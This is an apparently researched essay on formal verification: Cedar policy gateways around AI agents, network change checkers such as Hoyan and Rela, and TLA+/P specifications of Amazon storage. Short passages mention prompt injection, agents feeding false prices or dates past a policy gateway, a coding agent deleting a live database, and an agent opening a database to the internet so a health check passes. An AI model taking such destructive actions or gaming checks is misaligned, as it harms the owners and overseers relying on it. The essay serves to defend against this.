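Zelkova analyses a policy language that predates it. Cedar, a newer open-source language from Amazon, was designed so that programs could analyse it. Its policies consist of *permit* and *forbid* rules. As in the older language, a request is refused unless a rule permits it, and *forbid* rules override *permit* rules. Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, so a program can turn any policy into a formula.

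A proof about a policy is useful only if the software that enforces the policy follows the same rules. Cedar's developers wrote a compact model of the language in Lean, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs, and proved properties of the model, for example that a matching forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. Customers run a separate, faster program. The developers tested it by giving it and the model large numbers of random policies and requests and looking for any difference in the answers. This testing is very thorough, but it doesn't prove that the faster program is correct.

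Amazon now uses Cedar to limit AI agents. A language model only produces text, which the surrounding software turns into calls to tools such as "issue refund" or "restart server". AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for checking the agent's actions at this step, because models do not reliably distinguish commands from data and an attacker can hide instructions in what they read. AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, has a gateway between the agent and its tools. Once a policy is attached, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits and hides from the agent any tool that the policy would never allow it to use.

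Administrators can describe the rules in ordinary English, and a model translates them into Cedar. Because the model can make mistakes, AgentCore then analyses the result. For instance, it catches a rule that can never apply because it requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". It also compares old rules with new ones. In one of AWS's examples, a shop gives bulk discounts unless the order includes limited-edition goods, and somebody changes the exception to "limited-edition goods and more than 200 items". The added condition looks stricter, but it narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount it was previously refused. The analysis reports the new rules as more permissive. An infrastructure agent that edits its own organisation's policies would need this kind of check.

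Amazon made the policy feature generally available on 3 March 2026, initially in thirteen of its regions, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It has also applied Cedar to scripts run on production servers. Under the system described in AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution*, a Cedar policy must authorise each operation that touches the machine. Ordinarily a script inherits all the permissions of whoever runs it, so a script meant to read one log file may be able to do much more.

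### The box around the agent

Marc Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* makes the general case for this design. Brooker is an AWS engineer who works on agent policy, so he is arguing for something his employer sells. He says people want agents because they are flexible enough to get past obstacles that would stop an ordinary script. Careful prompting and training help an agent succeed at its task, but restricting what it can think reduces the flexibility that makes it useful and still gives no firm guarantee. He would instead control what the agent can do, with an exact, deterministic layer outside it. The agent runs in an isolated environment whose only exit is a gateway that applies the policy.

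His example is a customer-service agent that issues refunds. If the box limits each order to one refund, no larger than the purchase price, the company can work out the most it could lose. Like a relief valve, the limit works whatever the agent decides, so the company does not have to consider what a customer might talk the agent into.

The argument is sound, but it depends on the box enforcing those two rules, which are harder to write than they look. The sample Cedar policy in the essay checks only that the user is the refund agent and that the amount is below 500. Under that policy, the agent could refund $499 for a $40 kettle more than once.

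A rule can compare the refund with the purchase price only if the gateway knows the price. If the agent supplies both numbers, a false price will pass. AWS distinguishes between a customer's tier, which comes from a signed token that the model can't alter, and the order quantity, which comes from the model's own call. But another AWS example forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date and takes that date from the call. If the agent gave a wrong date within that window, a late refund would go through unless the refund tool looked up the order itself. Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness when they let models supply the version number for a database write.

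Enforcing the rule of one refund per order requires a record of earlier refunds, which Cedar doesn't keep. Brooker (2026), in *Music To Build Agents By*, recommends starting to think about agent policy with Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. Each bucketful is what he ordered, but together they flood the house. Around the end of July 2026, Amazon released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to what the agent has already done. For example, a rule can permit a sale of shares only if a matching approval came within the past hour, or cap the running total of an agent's payments.

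A limit on a total can fail if the rule counts the wrong events. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a $5,000 cap on transfers. If an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at the same moment, a rule that adds up completed transfers has none to count yet and allows all three. A rule that differs by one word, and adds up requested transfers instead, refuses the third.

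AWS's *Temporal policies*, the manual for these rules, explains that they count only what happened within one session and look back at most 24 hours. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new session restarts the count. A Dogwood rule against second refunds would therefore miss one issued two days later. The refund tool's own database is probably a better place to enforce that rule, since it can record that an order has already been refunded.

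Dogwood also gives up the ability to prove limits, which Cedar has. Cedar's analysis tools cannot handle conditions about the past, and InfoQ reports that this is why Amazon made Dogwood a separate language. Amazon is trying to recover some of that ability with Greenlight, available in preview from 1 December 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). Greenlight proposes rules for an agent and uses a solver to look for any order of tool calls that would break them. *AWS executives* (Faye, 2026) gives the example of an airline that rebooks 100,000 passengers a day, where a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 people. According to AWS, Greenlight recommended a rule that no passenger be left stranded and proved that it holds.

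Such a proof rests on assumptions about everything outside the rules. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade report, gives the views of the analyst Frank Dickson, who praises Amazon's documentation for listing these assumptions. The analysis assumes that each tool accurately reports what it did, so it does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". It also covers only the gateway that the customer names, and does not show that the agent has no other way out. Dickson argues more broadly that mathematics can show that a company's rules are consistent, but not that they are the right rules.

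### Authorised parties and wrong decisions

Suppose the shop proves that only its maintenance agent can delete tables from the database. The proof rules out deletions by strangers, the accountant and the customer-service agent, whatever requests they send. It does not help decide whether the maintenance agent should delete the orders table tonight. The coding agent that wiped a live website in July had its developer's permission to use the database, so a solver's proof that nobody else had access would not have prevented it from deleting the records.

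The owner could tighten the limit by forbidding deletion of any table labelled "live", but the proof would then rely on the labels being correct. Forbidding deletion altogether works better if the agent never needs to delete anything. Access proofs are strongest for actions that are wrong in every state, such as a stranger reading the invoices, because a single reference policy can rule them out permanently. They are weakest when the right party acts at the wrong time, because the policy doesn't contain the facts that make the action wrong.

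Access policies also do not govern every route into the shop. Some databases trust any machine that can connect to them. If the shop's database does, only the network configuration protects the customer records, and engineers have to analyse that separately.

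## Checking network configurations and network changes

Whether a stranger can connect to the shop's database depends on the routes that *packets*, the small units in which computers send data, can take through the network. Each packet has a *header* with its source and destination addresses. A *router*, a machine that passes packets on, looks up the destination in its *forwarding table*, which lists blocks of addresses and where to send packets for each block. If several blocks contain the destination, the router follows the entry for the smallest.

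Suppose the shop has opened a warehouse and moved its database to an address block of its own. Leaving aside the link to the internet, three routers connect the sites:

| Router | Destination block | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 10.0.1.0/24 | deliver to the web servers |
| Web | 10.0.2.0/24 | send to the database router |
| Web | 10.0.0.0/16 | send to the warehouse router |
| Warehouse | 10.0.3.0/24 | deliver to the warehouse's machines |
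| Warehouse | 10.0.0.0/16 | send to the web router |
| Database | 10.0.2.0/24 | deliver to the database |
| Database | 10.0.0.0/16 | send to the web router |

A *network verifier* can check all of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses a packet could be bound for without trying each one. The tables divide the addresses into five groups: the web servers' block, the database's block, the warehouse's block, the 64,768 other addresses that begin with 10.0, and everything else. Every router treats all the addresses in a group alike, so the verifier can follow one packet per group from each router, which makes 15 paths. Each path either ends or returns to a router it has already visited, so the calculation always finishes.

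These paths show which machines can reach each other. They also reveal a loop. The web router sends a packet for 10.0.9.9, an address no machine has, to the warehouse router, which sends it back, and this repeats until the packet's hop limit runs out. Testing a connection to every machine the shop owns would not reveal the loop. Replacing the web router's /16 entry with one for 10.0.3.0/24 removes it.

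Finally, the paths show whether the database is isolated. It currently isn't, because the web router forwards the warehouse's packets to it. If the engineers make the database router accept packets only from 10.0.1.0/24, the web servers' block, the verifier has to split its groups by source address too. It then finds that packets with warehouse addresses stop at the database router, but that a warehouse machine could get packets through by forging a web server's address as the source. The replies would go to the real web server, but the engineers would probably still want to know.

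### Predicting the tables

Engineers want these answers before they make a change, when the new tables do not exist yet. Routers in a large network build their own tables by exchanging announcements of the address blocks they can reach, mostly over the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Policies in each router's configuration determine which announcements it accepts, how it ranks them and which it passes on. Editing one router's configuration can therefore change the tables of many others.

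Hoyan, a verifier that the Chinese provider Alibaba Cloud built for the network linking its data centres, predicts routing tables by simulating the routing protocol. The simulation runs in rounds, as Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain in *New Evolution of Hoyan*. In each round, every router receives announcements, drops or alters them according to its policies, updates its table and announces its best routes to its neighbours. The simulation ends when no router receives anything new, which takes at most 20 rounds on Alibaba's network. Hoyan then sends recorded traffic through the predicted tables to find the load on each link and the path of each *flow*, a stream of packets between the same endpoints. Flows that match the same table entries at every router share a path, so Hoyan simulates only one of them, which reduces the number of flows it simulates roughly a hundredfold.

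Alibaba started the project in 2017, and its demands have grown a great deal since:

| | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Routers | hundreds | more than 2,000 |
| Address blocks | about 10,000 | about 1 million |
| Flows | none | about 1 billion |
| Required run time | hours | minutes |

The original version ran on one server and took more than half an hour to simulate every address block. The current one divides the work among ten servers and takes 6.6 minutes for the routes and 3.6 for the traffic. This is fast enough for urgent changes, and it lets operators compare the prediction with the live network soon enough after a change to reverse it.

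### What Hoyan catches and misses

Of the risky changes that Hoyan caught in 2024, 37.5% contained wrong commands, such as a mistyped router name, and 34.4% had flaws in the plan itself. Another 15.6% would have triggered errors already in the network. In one such case, operators planned to move some traffic to a new router by deleting a blocking rule from two routers, so that a permitting rule below it would take effect. One of the two routers had no permitting rule, which had been harmless while the blocking rule was in place. After the change, that router's traffic would have taken a detour and overloaded a link.

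Yuan and colleagues report that configuration mistakes once caused 56% of incidents on Alibaba's network and now cause 5%. These are shares rather than counts, and Alibaba rebuilt much of the network over the same years, so Hoyan may not account for the whole drop. The remaining mistakes involve settings that Hoyan does not model, such as the largest packet size a link accepts.

Hoyan's predictions can also be wrong, so every day it compares them with measurements from the live network. Just over half of the problems this comparison exposed in six months of 2022 and 2023 came from the monitoring data, such as missing routes or an outdated map of the links. Others came from differences between manufacturers. One manufacturer's routers set the cost of certain routes to zero, so a router used one path where Hoyan had predicted two. The team has found 16 new differences of this kind. BGP can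 also settle into more than one stable result, and the simulation may reach a different one from the real network.

### The missing specification

A verifier can find a fault only by comparing the network with a statement of how it should behave. Every day Hoyan tests the live network against dozens of invariants, for instance that all the routers in a group hold the same address blocks. *Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives two other examples, that the network never blocks DNS lookups and that it always blocks remote logins from outside. Such invariants are worth writing down because they stay true for years, but they are too coarse to specify which of two regions a customer's traffic should cross.

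A complete specification would have to include the right path for every flow. The Alibaba network that Xu and colleagues studied has about a thousand routers and a million groups of flows with different paths. Somebody would have to write down the path for each group and revise the list after every change. Nobody knows enough to do this, because many people have edited the configuration over many years.

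Even a routine change is hard to specify completely. Suppose engineers want to move all traffic from one link to another so they can repair the first. They need to know that all of it has left the old link and gone only to the new one, and that no other traffic has moved. An engineer can easily check that the old path is gone and the new one exists, but this doesn't show whether the change has disturbed other traffic.

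Yuan and colleagues describe how this gap nearly caused an overload. An operator wanted to send traffic for a list of IPv6 destinations through a different internet provider, but used the command for lists of older IPv4 addresses. On this make of router, that command applied the change to every IPv6 destination. Hoyan correctly confirmed that the listed destinations would move, and the operator noticed a problem only because a separate check predicted overloaded links. When the operator added a requirement that all other routes stay the same, Hoyan showed that the other IPv6 destinations would move too.

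### Describing the change instead of the network

A *relational specification* states what a network change should alter and, by default, requires everything else to stay the same. A checker needs both the old and new networks to evaluate it, but the specification can be short because its length depends on the size of the change, not the size of the network.

Xu and colleagues built a language and checker for such specifications, called Rela. Their main example is a real Alibaba change, meant to stop traffic from region A to region D from passing through region B. The old path ran through router groups A1, B1, B2, B3 and D1, and the new one was to run through A1, A2, A3 and D1. The engineers needed three weeks and four attempts:

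- The first attempt had no effect on this traffic, because routers in region B gave their own routes a higher preference, and preference overrides path length.
- The second moved the traffic off its old path, but a typing error also diverted other traffic.
- The third corrected the typing error. The engineers then noticed that the traffic they had moved was still passing through B3, because of an old mistake in the link costs. This had also happened in the second attempt, but they had missed it among 46 groups of changed flows.
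- The fourth worked.

With some names changed, the Rela specification for this change is:

```
spec middle   := { a1.*d1 : any(a1a2a3d1); }
spec journey  := { a* : preserve;  middle;  d* : preserve; }
spec others   := { .* : preserve; }
spec change   := journey >> others
```

The first line covers every stretch of path from group A1 to group D1, whatever lies between. It requires the traffic to go through A2 and A3, using any routers in those groups. The second line keeps the parts of the path before A1 and after D1 unchanged, so the engineer does not need to know what they are. The third keeps every path the same, and the last applies that rule only to paths that `journey` does not cover.

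To check a change, Rela takes the old paths and the new paths of each group of flows, rewrites both sets according to the specification, and tests whether the results are equal. For `preserve` in a zone Z, the test is simply

$$\text{old} \cap Z = \text{new} \cap Z$$

For `any`, Rela replaces the old stretch with a placeholder, #, and replaces the new stretch with # only if it is one that the specification permits. Let x and y be the unknown beginning and end of a path. The third attempt then gives

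$$\begin{aligned} \text{old:}\quad & x\,A_1B_1B_2B_3D_1\,y \;\to\; x\,\#\,y \\ \text{new:}\quad & x\,A_1A_2A_3B_3D_1\,y \;\to\; x\,A_1A_2A_3B_3D_1\,y \end{aligned}$$

The results differ because the new path still contains B3, so Rela reports the flow together with both paths.

When Xu and colleagues ran Rela on the second attempt, it reported both the wrong path and the diverted traffic, under different parts of the specification, which would have made the third attempt unnecessary. But on the first attempt Rela also reported 17 changes to other traffic, all of them harmless side effects or simulator errors, and the researchers had to add a clause to allow them. Requiring everything else to stay exactly the same is often too strict for a real network, but each exception makes a real fault a little easier to miss.

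To test how widely Rela applies, the researchers used engineers' change tickets to write specifications for every change that Alibaba's technical committee had reviewed as high-risk between June 2023 and January 2024. There were a few dozen at most. Rela could fully express the intended effect on forwarding for 97% of the changes, and 93% needed fewer than ten basic rules. Half needed only the rule that no path should change, because engineers often reorganise a configuration without wanting to move traffic. These counts leave out clauses for harmless side effects. Most of the effects Rela could not express were limits on the number of parallel paths, such as the 128 that some router hardware can handle. A quarter of the changes also had aims other than forwarding, which Rela does not cover. Checking took less than 20 minutes for 80% of the changes, not counting the time to simulate the two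 networks.

Alibaba was still adding Rela to its change process when Xu and colleagues published these results. In November 2024, Mahajan and Walker reported in *Specifying and Verifying Network-wide Properties of Dynamic Data Planes* that an unnamed large cloud provider was using Rela to validate all its complex changes. Yuan and colleagues list Rela as Hoyan's language for changes to paths. Alibaba has since added a similar language for changes to the routes themselves, which its operators use for roughly ten changes a week.

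### Packet headers and single lines

Rela treats a network as a set of paths, so it cannot describe a change that alters the packets themselves. Relational NetKAT, which Xu, Kincaid and colleagues (2026), in *Network Change Validation with Relational NetKAT*, introduced, records the header at every step as well as the location. It can therefore describe firewall rules, the translation of private addresses into public ones, and tunnels that wrap a packet in a second header. Its basic check is

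$$K_{\text{old}} \triangleright R = K_{\text{new}}$$

Here K_old is the set of journeys that packets can make through the old network, and R is the engineer's description of the change. Applying R to K_old gives the journeys that the new network should have, and K_new is the set it actually has. If the change is to block one source address at a firewall, R removes the journeys that packets from that address make through the firewall and keeps all the others. A journey missing from K_new means that the change broke something, and an extra one means that it let through something it shouldn't have.

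Relational NetKAT also covers packets that nobody has sent yet. Alibaba's engineers check only the flows they recorded in the past hour, to keep the results manageable. They would miss a change that opened a path to outsiders if no outsider had sent anything in that hour. Wider coverage takes longer to check. On Alibaba's data, Relational NetKAT was roughly 50 to 60 times slower than Rela, though each check averaged less than half a second. On a network of 17 devices with over 200,000 lines of routing policy, checks that involved tunnels or address translation took between 7 and 29 seconds. Neither tool handles firewalls that remember earlier connections.

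These tools check a finished change, but an engineer also needs to know which lines are safe to edit. *Explainable Network Verification via Localized Subspecification* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents SpecLens, which works out what each line must satisfy for a verified property to remain true. SpecLens first simulates the network to find the routes that each router receives and chooses. It then replaces one value in a line with a variable and uses an SMT solver, the kind of program behind Zelkova, to find which values would leave the router's choices unchanged. For example, a line might admit routes for all of 10.0.0.0/8 when the property needs only 10.1.0.0/16. SpecLens would report that the line has to cover the smaller block, so an engineer could safely narrow the line to that block. In Internet2, a real network with nearly 90,000 separate settings, only 1.8% of the settings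 had any such constraint for a given destination.

Zhang and colleagues asked 15 professional network operators and 8 graduate students to judge which configuration edits were safe. When participants could see the constraints, they were 52% more accurate and took 23% less time, although the accuracy gain was statistically significant only on the two harder tasks. Seven participants consulted AI assistants, which sometimes answered incorrectly when given only the configuration but correctly when also given the constraints. In one case, an assistant correctly explained what a line did but missed its effect further along the network, and a professional operator approved an unsafe edit.

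The constraints protect the current routing, so they rule out some harmless edits. They also assume that only one line changes. If two lines admit the same destination, either can change freely because the other still admits it, but changing both cuts the destination off. Two agents editing separately could cause this, much like the two agents in He and Yu's example that each took a machine out of service. SpecLens can compute a joint constraint for several edits, but only if it is given all of them.

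### An agent asked to change one thing

Suppose the shop's web servers lose their connection to the database, and the agent restores it by opening the database to the whole internet. The website works again, so a health check passes. An invariant would catch the mistake only if somebody had written one restricting outside access to the database. A relational specification would require that the web servers' packets reach the database again and that the network treat all other packets as before. Relational NetKAT's check over all possible packets would then fail and could show an outsider's packet reaching the database. The owner could write this specification without anticipating outside access or knowing what the shop's other connections are for.

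A relational specification limits how a network may change from one state to the next, but not which states it may be in, so it is not quite an operating envelope. If the network is safe today and each change does only what people intend, it will stay safe as long as their intentions are sound. But a long series of approved changes could lead to any state, so engineers still need invariants, which must hold whatever the last change was.

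Some automation already uses such checks. At Alibaba, software makes low-risk changes and sends Hoyan roughly a hundred verification requests a week, compared with about ten from people. An infrastructure agent could use the same interface, but someone has to write the specification. Yuan and colleagues describe an operator who specified the intended effect correctly but forgot to require that everything else stay the same. The change passed Hoyan's checks but altered other routes, and the operators had to reverse it. Alibaba's tools now add the requirement that everything else stay the same by default. When an agent makes the change, the surrounding software should add this requirement, because an agent that writes both the change and its specification may repeat the same misunderstanding in both.

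### Faults that a comparison misses

Requiring everything else to stay the same also preserves existing faults. If the shop's engineers had never noticed the loop between the web and warehouse routers, every later change that left it alone would pass the check. A comparison exposes an old error only when a change makes that error affect traffic, as happened with the missing rule at Alibaba.

To check a change, the checker compares simulations of the network before and after it. If engineers install new software on a router and require every path to stay the same, the checker can't detect a bug in the new software that the simulator does not model. Running copies of the real device software reduces this problem.

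Traffic can follow the path that engineers specified and still overload the links. Hoyan checks for this separately by comparing predicted loads with limits that operators set, but it bases its predictions on recorded traffic, so a link that passes the check may still be overloaded on the busiest shopping day of the year.

The comparison also covers only the network's states before and after a change. If engineers update routers one after another, the network passes through mixed states that match neither. Alibaba also plans to verify changes while they are under way.

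A checker also cannot detect that the intended change is a bad idea. Suppose the owner asks the agent to give a delivery partner access to the database, but the partner only needs a page showing where each parcel is. The agent makes the change correctly, and the checker proves that the partner can now connect to the database and that nothing else has changed.

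## Which properties of distributed systems engineers have managed to specify

A network check can prove that the web servers' requests reach the shop's database, but not that the database gives the right answers. Right answers are harder to guarantee once the shop keeps a second copy of the database so that one broken disk doesn't stop sales. The machines holding the two copies form a *distributed system*, which means they cooperate by exchanging messages, and those messages can arrive late or never. After a customer buys the last kettle, the second copy might still list it as in stock.

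The invariant the shop wants is that a read returns the latest acknowledged write, meaning the latest change that the database has confirmed to whoever made it. Whether a design satisfies this depends on the order in which messages, crashes and restarts happen, and there are too many orders to test by hand. Engineers describe the design in a small model and use a program to check the possible orders.

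### A model of two copies

A *design model* consists of variables, their starting values and a list of *actions*, each with a condition under which it can happen and an effect on the variables. The best-known language for such models is *TLA+*, which Leslie Lamport based on set theory and logic. Its *model checker*, a program called TLC, applies every action possible in the starting state, then does the same for each new state until no more appear. It tests the invariants in every state.

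Suppose the only change is from "one kettle left" (old) to "sold out" (new). Copy A receives the change and passes it to copy B, and customers may read from any copy that is running. The model has five actions:

```
Write        A records the new value
Copy         if A has the new value and B is running, B records it
Acknowledge  if A has the new value, and B has it or is stopped,
             the database confirms the change
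Stop         B stops
Start        B starts again, holding whatever it held before
```

The condition on Acknowledge is a compromise. If the database always waited for B, a broken B would block every sale.

The invariant is that once the database has acknowledged the change, every running copy holds the new value. The variables are A's value, B's value, whether the database has acknowledged the change, and whether B is running, which makes 16 combinations. The actions can reach ten of them, and one of those ten breaks the invariant. Because TLC works outward from the start one step at a time, it finds a shortest path to the fault:

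| Action | A | B | Acknowledged | B running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | old | old | no | yes |
| Write | new | old | no | yes |
| Stop | new | old | no | no |
| Acknowledge | new | old | yes | no |
| Start | new | old | yes | yes |

A customer whose request now goes to B sees a kettle that the shop has already sold. Each action looks reasonable on its own. If the engineers change Start so that B first copies A's value, the system can reach only nine states, and the invariant holds in all of them.

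This model still assumes that A never stops. Suppose that B stops, A records a change and the database acknowledges it, and then A stops too. When B restarts, it cannot copy the change from A, so it must either reply with the old value or wait for A to return. Waiting satisfies the invariant, but so would never replying to any request. Engineers therefore specify two kinds of property. A *safety* property requires that nothing bad happens, and a *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a reply to every request.

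Models of real systems have far more states. In one check of a replication system, TLC generated 1.9 billion states, 393 million of them distinct. Engineers keep the number manageable by modelling only a few copies and changes, so the result strictly holds only for a system of that size.

### What Amazon specified

Amazon's engineers have used TLA+, a formal specification language, since 2011. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes its use on ten large systems. One was DynamoDB, the database service whose address disappeared in the October 2025 outage. Rath had designed the way DynamoDB replicates data, tested the code against simulated network faults, and written informal proofs that exposed several errors. He then learned TLA+ and modelled the design in a couple of weeks. TLC, the TLA+ model checker, ran on ten machines and found a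 bug that could lose data, which reviews and testing had missed. The shortest sequence of events that triggered the bug had 35 steps. Newcombe and colleagues write that Amazon had seen many combinations of events at least as complicated, so the bug could not be dismissed as too unlikely to matter.

Model checking also exposes faulty bug fixes. Another of the engineers, Bogdan Munteanu, modelled an algorithm with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. TLC found the bug in seconds. It then showed that the same problem could still occur another way after the team's fix, which had already passed review. TLC found no errors in a stronger fix.

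Many engineers at Amazon struggled with TLA+ because it resembles mathematics more than programming, so the company turned to P, as *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) explains. In P, a design is a set of state machines that send each other messages. Copies A and B would each be one machine, and P's checker would try different orders of messages and failures.

Amazon's storage service, S3, once had much the same fault as the two-copy model. Very occasionally, a read returned an older version of a file because the new version had not yet reached every machine. According to All Things Distributed's *Diving Deep on S3 Consistency* (2021), this was acceptable in 2006, when customers used S3 for website images and backups. To eliminate the fault, the S3 team had to redesign the protocols of the index that records where files are. They modelled the new design in the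 language P and removed several errors early in development.

A model can also show that a design does more than safety requires. When a transaction changes data on several machines, the machines must exchange messages before they commit it. Engineers who modelled this protocol for Aurora, another Amazon database, found that they could cut it from two network round trips to 1.5 without giving up any safety property.

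The work described so far concerns designs. When engineers asked how they could know that the running code followed the checked design, Newcombe and colleagues answered in 2015, "we do not know". Amazon built PObserve in 2023 to narrow this gap, using the logs that a service already writes. According to P's documentation, engineers supply a parser that turns log lines into time-stamped events. PObserve sorts the events from all machines into one sequence and checks it against the P specification. In the shop example, the specification would keep track of the last acknowledged stock level and compare each read with it.

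Chamayou, Loillier and colleagues, in *Validating System Executions with the TLA+ Tools*, describe a similar method developed at Microsoft and the University of Lorraine. If T is the set of behaviours consistent with the log and S the set that the specification allows, the log passes when

$$T \cap S \neq \emptyset$$

The log records only some events, so it is usually consistent with many behaviours, and the check passes if any one of them is acceptable. The check will therefore miss more faults when the log is sparse.

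### Testing ShardStore against a simple table

Amazon went further with ShardStore, the program that keeps S3's data on disks, and compared the code itself with a specification. ShardStore's job is simple to describe, since it stores a value under a key and returns it on request, but doing this quickly, for many users at once, on disks that fail, takes over 40,000 lines of code. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes the specification, which the team wrote as a set of *reference models*, very simple programs that do the same jobs as the real code. The reference model for ShardStore's index, for example, is an ordinary in-memory table from keys to values. All the reference models together take 450 lines.

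The team then used *property-based testing*, in which a tool generates random inputs and checks that a stated property holds for each. Here each input is a sequence of operations, such as storing a value, reading one, reclaiming disk space and rebooting. The test applies each operation to both ShardStore and the reference model and compares the results. Reads of random keys would rarely find a stored value, so the tool chooses keys it has already stored more often.

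Crashes complicate the comparison because the table in the reference model never loses data, while a real system can lose data that has not yet reached the disk. Each write in ShardStore therefore returns a receipt that shows whether the data are safely on disk. After a simulated crash, the test requires ShardStore to return every value whose receipt showed it as safe, unless a later write replaced it. The test also requires every receipt to show "safe" after a normal shutdown, because otherwise a program could pass by never marking anything as safe.

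When a random sequence fails, the tool simplifies it. It removes an operation or shrinks a number, reruns the test, and keeps the change if the test still fails. One failing sequence had 61 operations, including nine crashes and 14 writes totalling 226 kibibytes. The tool reduced it to six operations, with one crash and two writes totalling two bytes. This works only if the same sequence always produces the same result, so the team removed or controlled every source of randomness in the code. *Deterministic simulation*, which Amazon also uses widely, extends this control to an entire distributed system. The simulator decides the timing and order of every message, so an engineer can make one machine fail at a chosen point in a protocol and replay that run exactly.

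These methods stopped 16 faults from reaching customers. Five arose in ordinary operation, five after crashes, and six when several tasks ran at once. One of the crash faults occurred only when a piece of data barely spilled onto a second page, a crash lost only that page, and the last bytes of a random identifier matched a marker. ShardStore could then lose a different piece of data that it had already recorded as safe. The random tests found this fault without help. Two of the 16 faults were in the reference models, so even a 450-line specification needed checking.

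Two specialists worked full time for nine months on the ShardStore specifications and their tests, and a third did so for three months. The specifications and tests come to about 8,900 lines, a fifth as long as the implementation, whereas fully proved storage systems need three to ten times as much proof as code. The ShardStore team's own engineers later took over most of the work. Amazon runs the tests on hundreds of millions of scenarios before each release, according to Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning*.

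Passing the tests doesn't prove that the code is correct. They missed one bug in the code that fetches data missing from the *cache*, a fast temporary store, because every test used a cache so large that this code hardly ever ran. An engineer noticed the bug in review.

### The properties that resisted

| Property | What it means for the shop | How engineers have checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | A confirmed order never disappears | Random tests with crashes on ShardStore; TLA+ model of DynamoDB |
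| Consistency | A read returns the latest confirmed stock level | P model of S3's index |
| Isolation | Two customers who check out at once do not corrupt each other's orders | Random transactions with injected faults on Aurora |
| Agreement | A and B never confirm different orders under the same number | TLA+ models of replication protocols |
| Room to keep working | The database does not waste disk space | No exact specification for ShardStore |
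| Speed under load | Pages stay fast on the busiest day | Simulations and load tests |

Engineers can specify the right answer for durability, consistency, isolation and agreement without describing how the system works, because it is usually what a single machine would do if it handled one request at a time and never failed. For example, Amazon tests the version of Aurora that splits data across machines by generating random queries and comparing its answers with those of the version that does not split data.

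Bornholt and colleagues had no standard for judging when a storage system should run out of disk space. Every storage system uses some space for its own records, and the amount depends on the implementation. Engineers therefore cannot distinguish a leak from ordinary overhead just by running a test that fills the disk. Bornholt and colleagues checked availability and performance with other methods, such as load tests and gradual releases.

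Response times were hard to specify, even though TLA+ can express a limit on them. Newcombe and colleagues explain that a strict limit would be unrealistic because Amazon's disks, operating systems and networks guarantee no timings. Short delays are acceptable and prolonged ones are not, but the engineers knew of no feasible way to predict when a real system would go from one to the other. They were concerned about slowdowns that make themselves worse, as when customers' programs retry slow requests and so add to the load. Ten years later, Brooker and Desai write that these *metastable failures* do not fit neatly into the categories of safety or liveness. A shop's database could satisfy both by eventually answering every request correctly, even if the answers came long after the customers had left. Amazon increasingly uses simulations to estimate such behaviour, but Brooker and Desai call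 the tools early-stage and the modelling expensive.

### What the agent cannot break, and what it can

Newcombe and colleagues also modeled the environment, including the actions of human operators. If the invariant holds for every order of events in the model, it holds whether an engineer or an infrastructure agent stops copy B, and whatever their reason. The database itself maintains the invariant, so the agent needs no instructions about it.

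This protection covers only the events in the model. The two-copy model has no action for restoring A from a backup. An agent that restored A from yesterday's backup would bring back the old value after the database had acknowledged the new one, and B would copy the old value the next time it restarted. ShardStore had a milder problem of this kind. One of its 16 faults could lose data when somebody took a disk out of service and later put it back, a routine maintenance job that an agent might well do.

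An invariant about data also does not keep the service running. If two agents each stopped one of three copies, as in He and Yu's example, a database that needs two copies to agree would refuse the shop's new orders, even though its data was still correct.

Deletion is a larger gap in these specifications. Bornholt and colleagues define durability so that ShardStore may lose data only when the specification allows it, for example after a delete command. The database that the coding agent wiped in July could have satisfied a durability invariant throughout, because it was executing the agent's commands.

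Engineers have also given the control plane, through which an agent acts, less attention than the storage beneath it. In 2021 the ShardStore team lacked complete reference models for some control-plane operations, and *Scaling Correctness*, an Antithesis podcast episode with Brooker, still lists control planes among the challenges for these methods.

Engineers can also use specifications to monitor a system while an agent is working on it. PObserve could show that reads started returning stale data soon after the agent's last change, which would be a good reason to reverse that change. But PObserve analyses logs, so it detects a fault only after it has happened. An *assertion*, a check inside the program that some part of the invariant still holds, can stop an operation before it does damage.

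Durability allows early warning because a service can keep several copies of a file and count the intact ones, which are lost one at a time before the file itself is lost. AWS says that S3 has programs that continuously inspect every byte it stores and start a repair as soon as they find signs of decay. The number of intact copies meets all four tests of an envelope: operators can measure it, they know it must not reach zero, the loss of one copy gives warning, and making another copy is a safe fallback. This protects against failing disks but not against a mistaken delete command, which removes every copy.

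### Specifications written by language models

Specifications have been scarce mainly because writing them takes skill and time. Brooker and Desai expected language models to help, and researchers have since measured how much they do.

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang et al., late 2025) tested how well AI models could write TLA+ specifications of real systems from their source code. The models did well on a *spinlock*, a few lines of code that let one task at a time use a resource. They did poorly on Raft, a widely used protocol by which copies of a system agree on a sequence of changes.

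Writing a specification from an English description is harder still. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) found that the best model wrote valid TLA+ 87% of the time but a correct specification only 16% of the time, or 26% when told the names the checker expected. A specification can also pass without describing how the system behaves. If the Write action were removed from the two-copy model, for example, nothing would ever change and the invariant would hold in every state. When the researchers excluded such specifications, and those whose invariants ruled nothing out, the success rate across all models fell from 10.0% to 1.7%.

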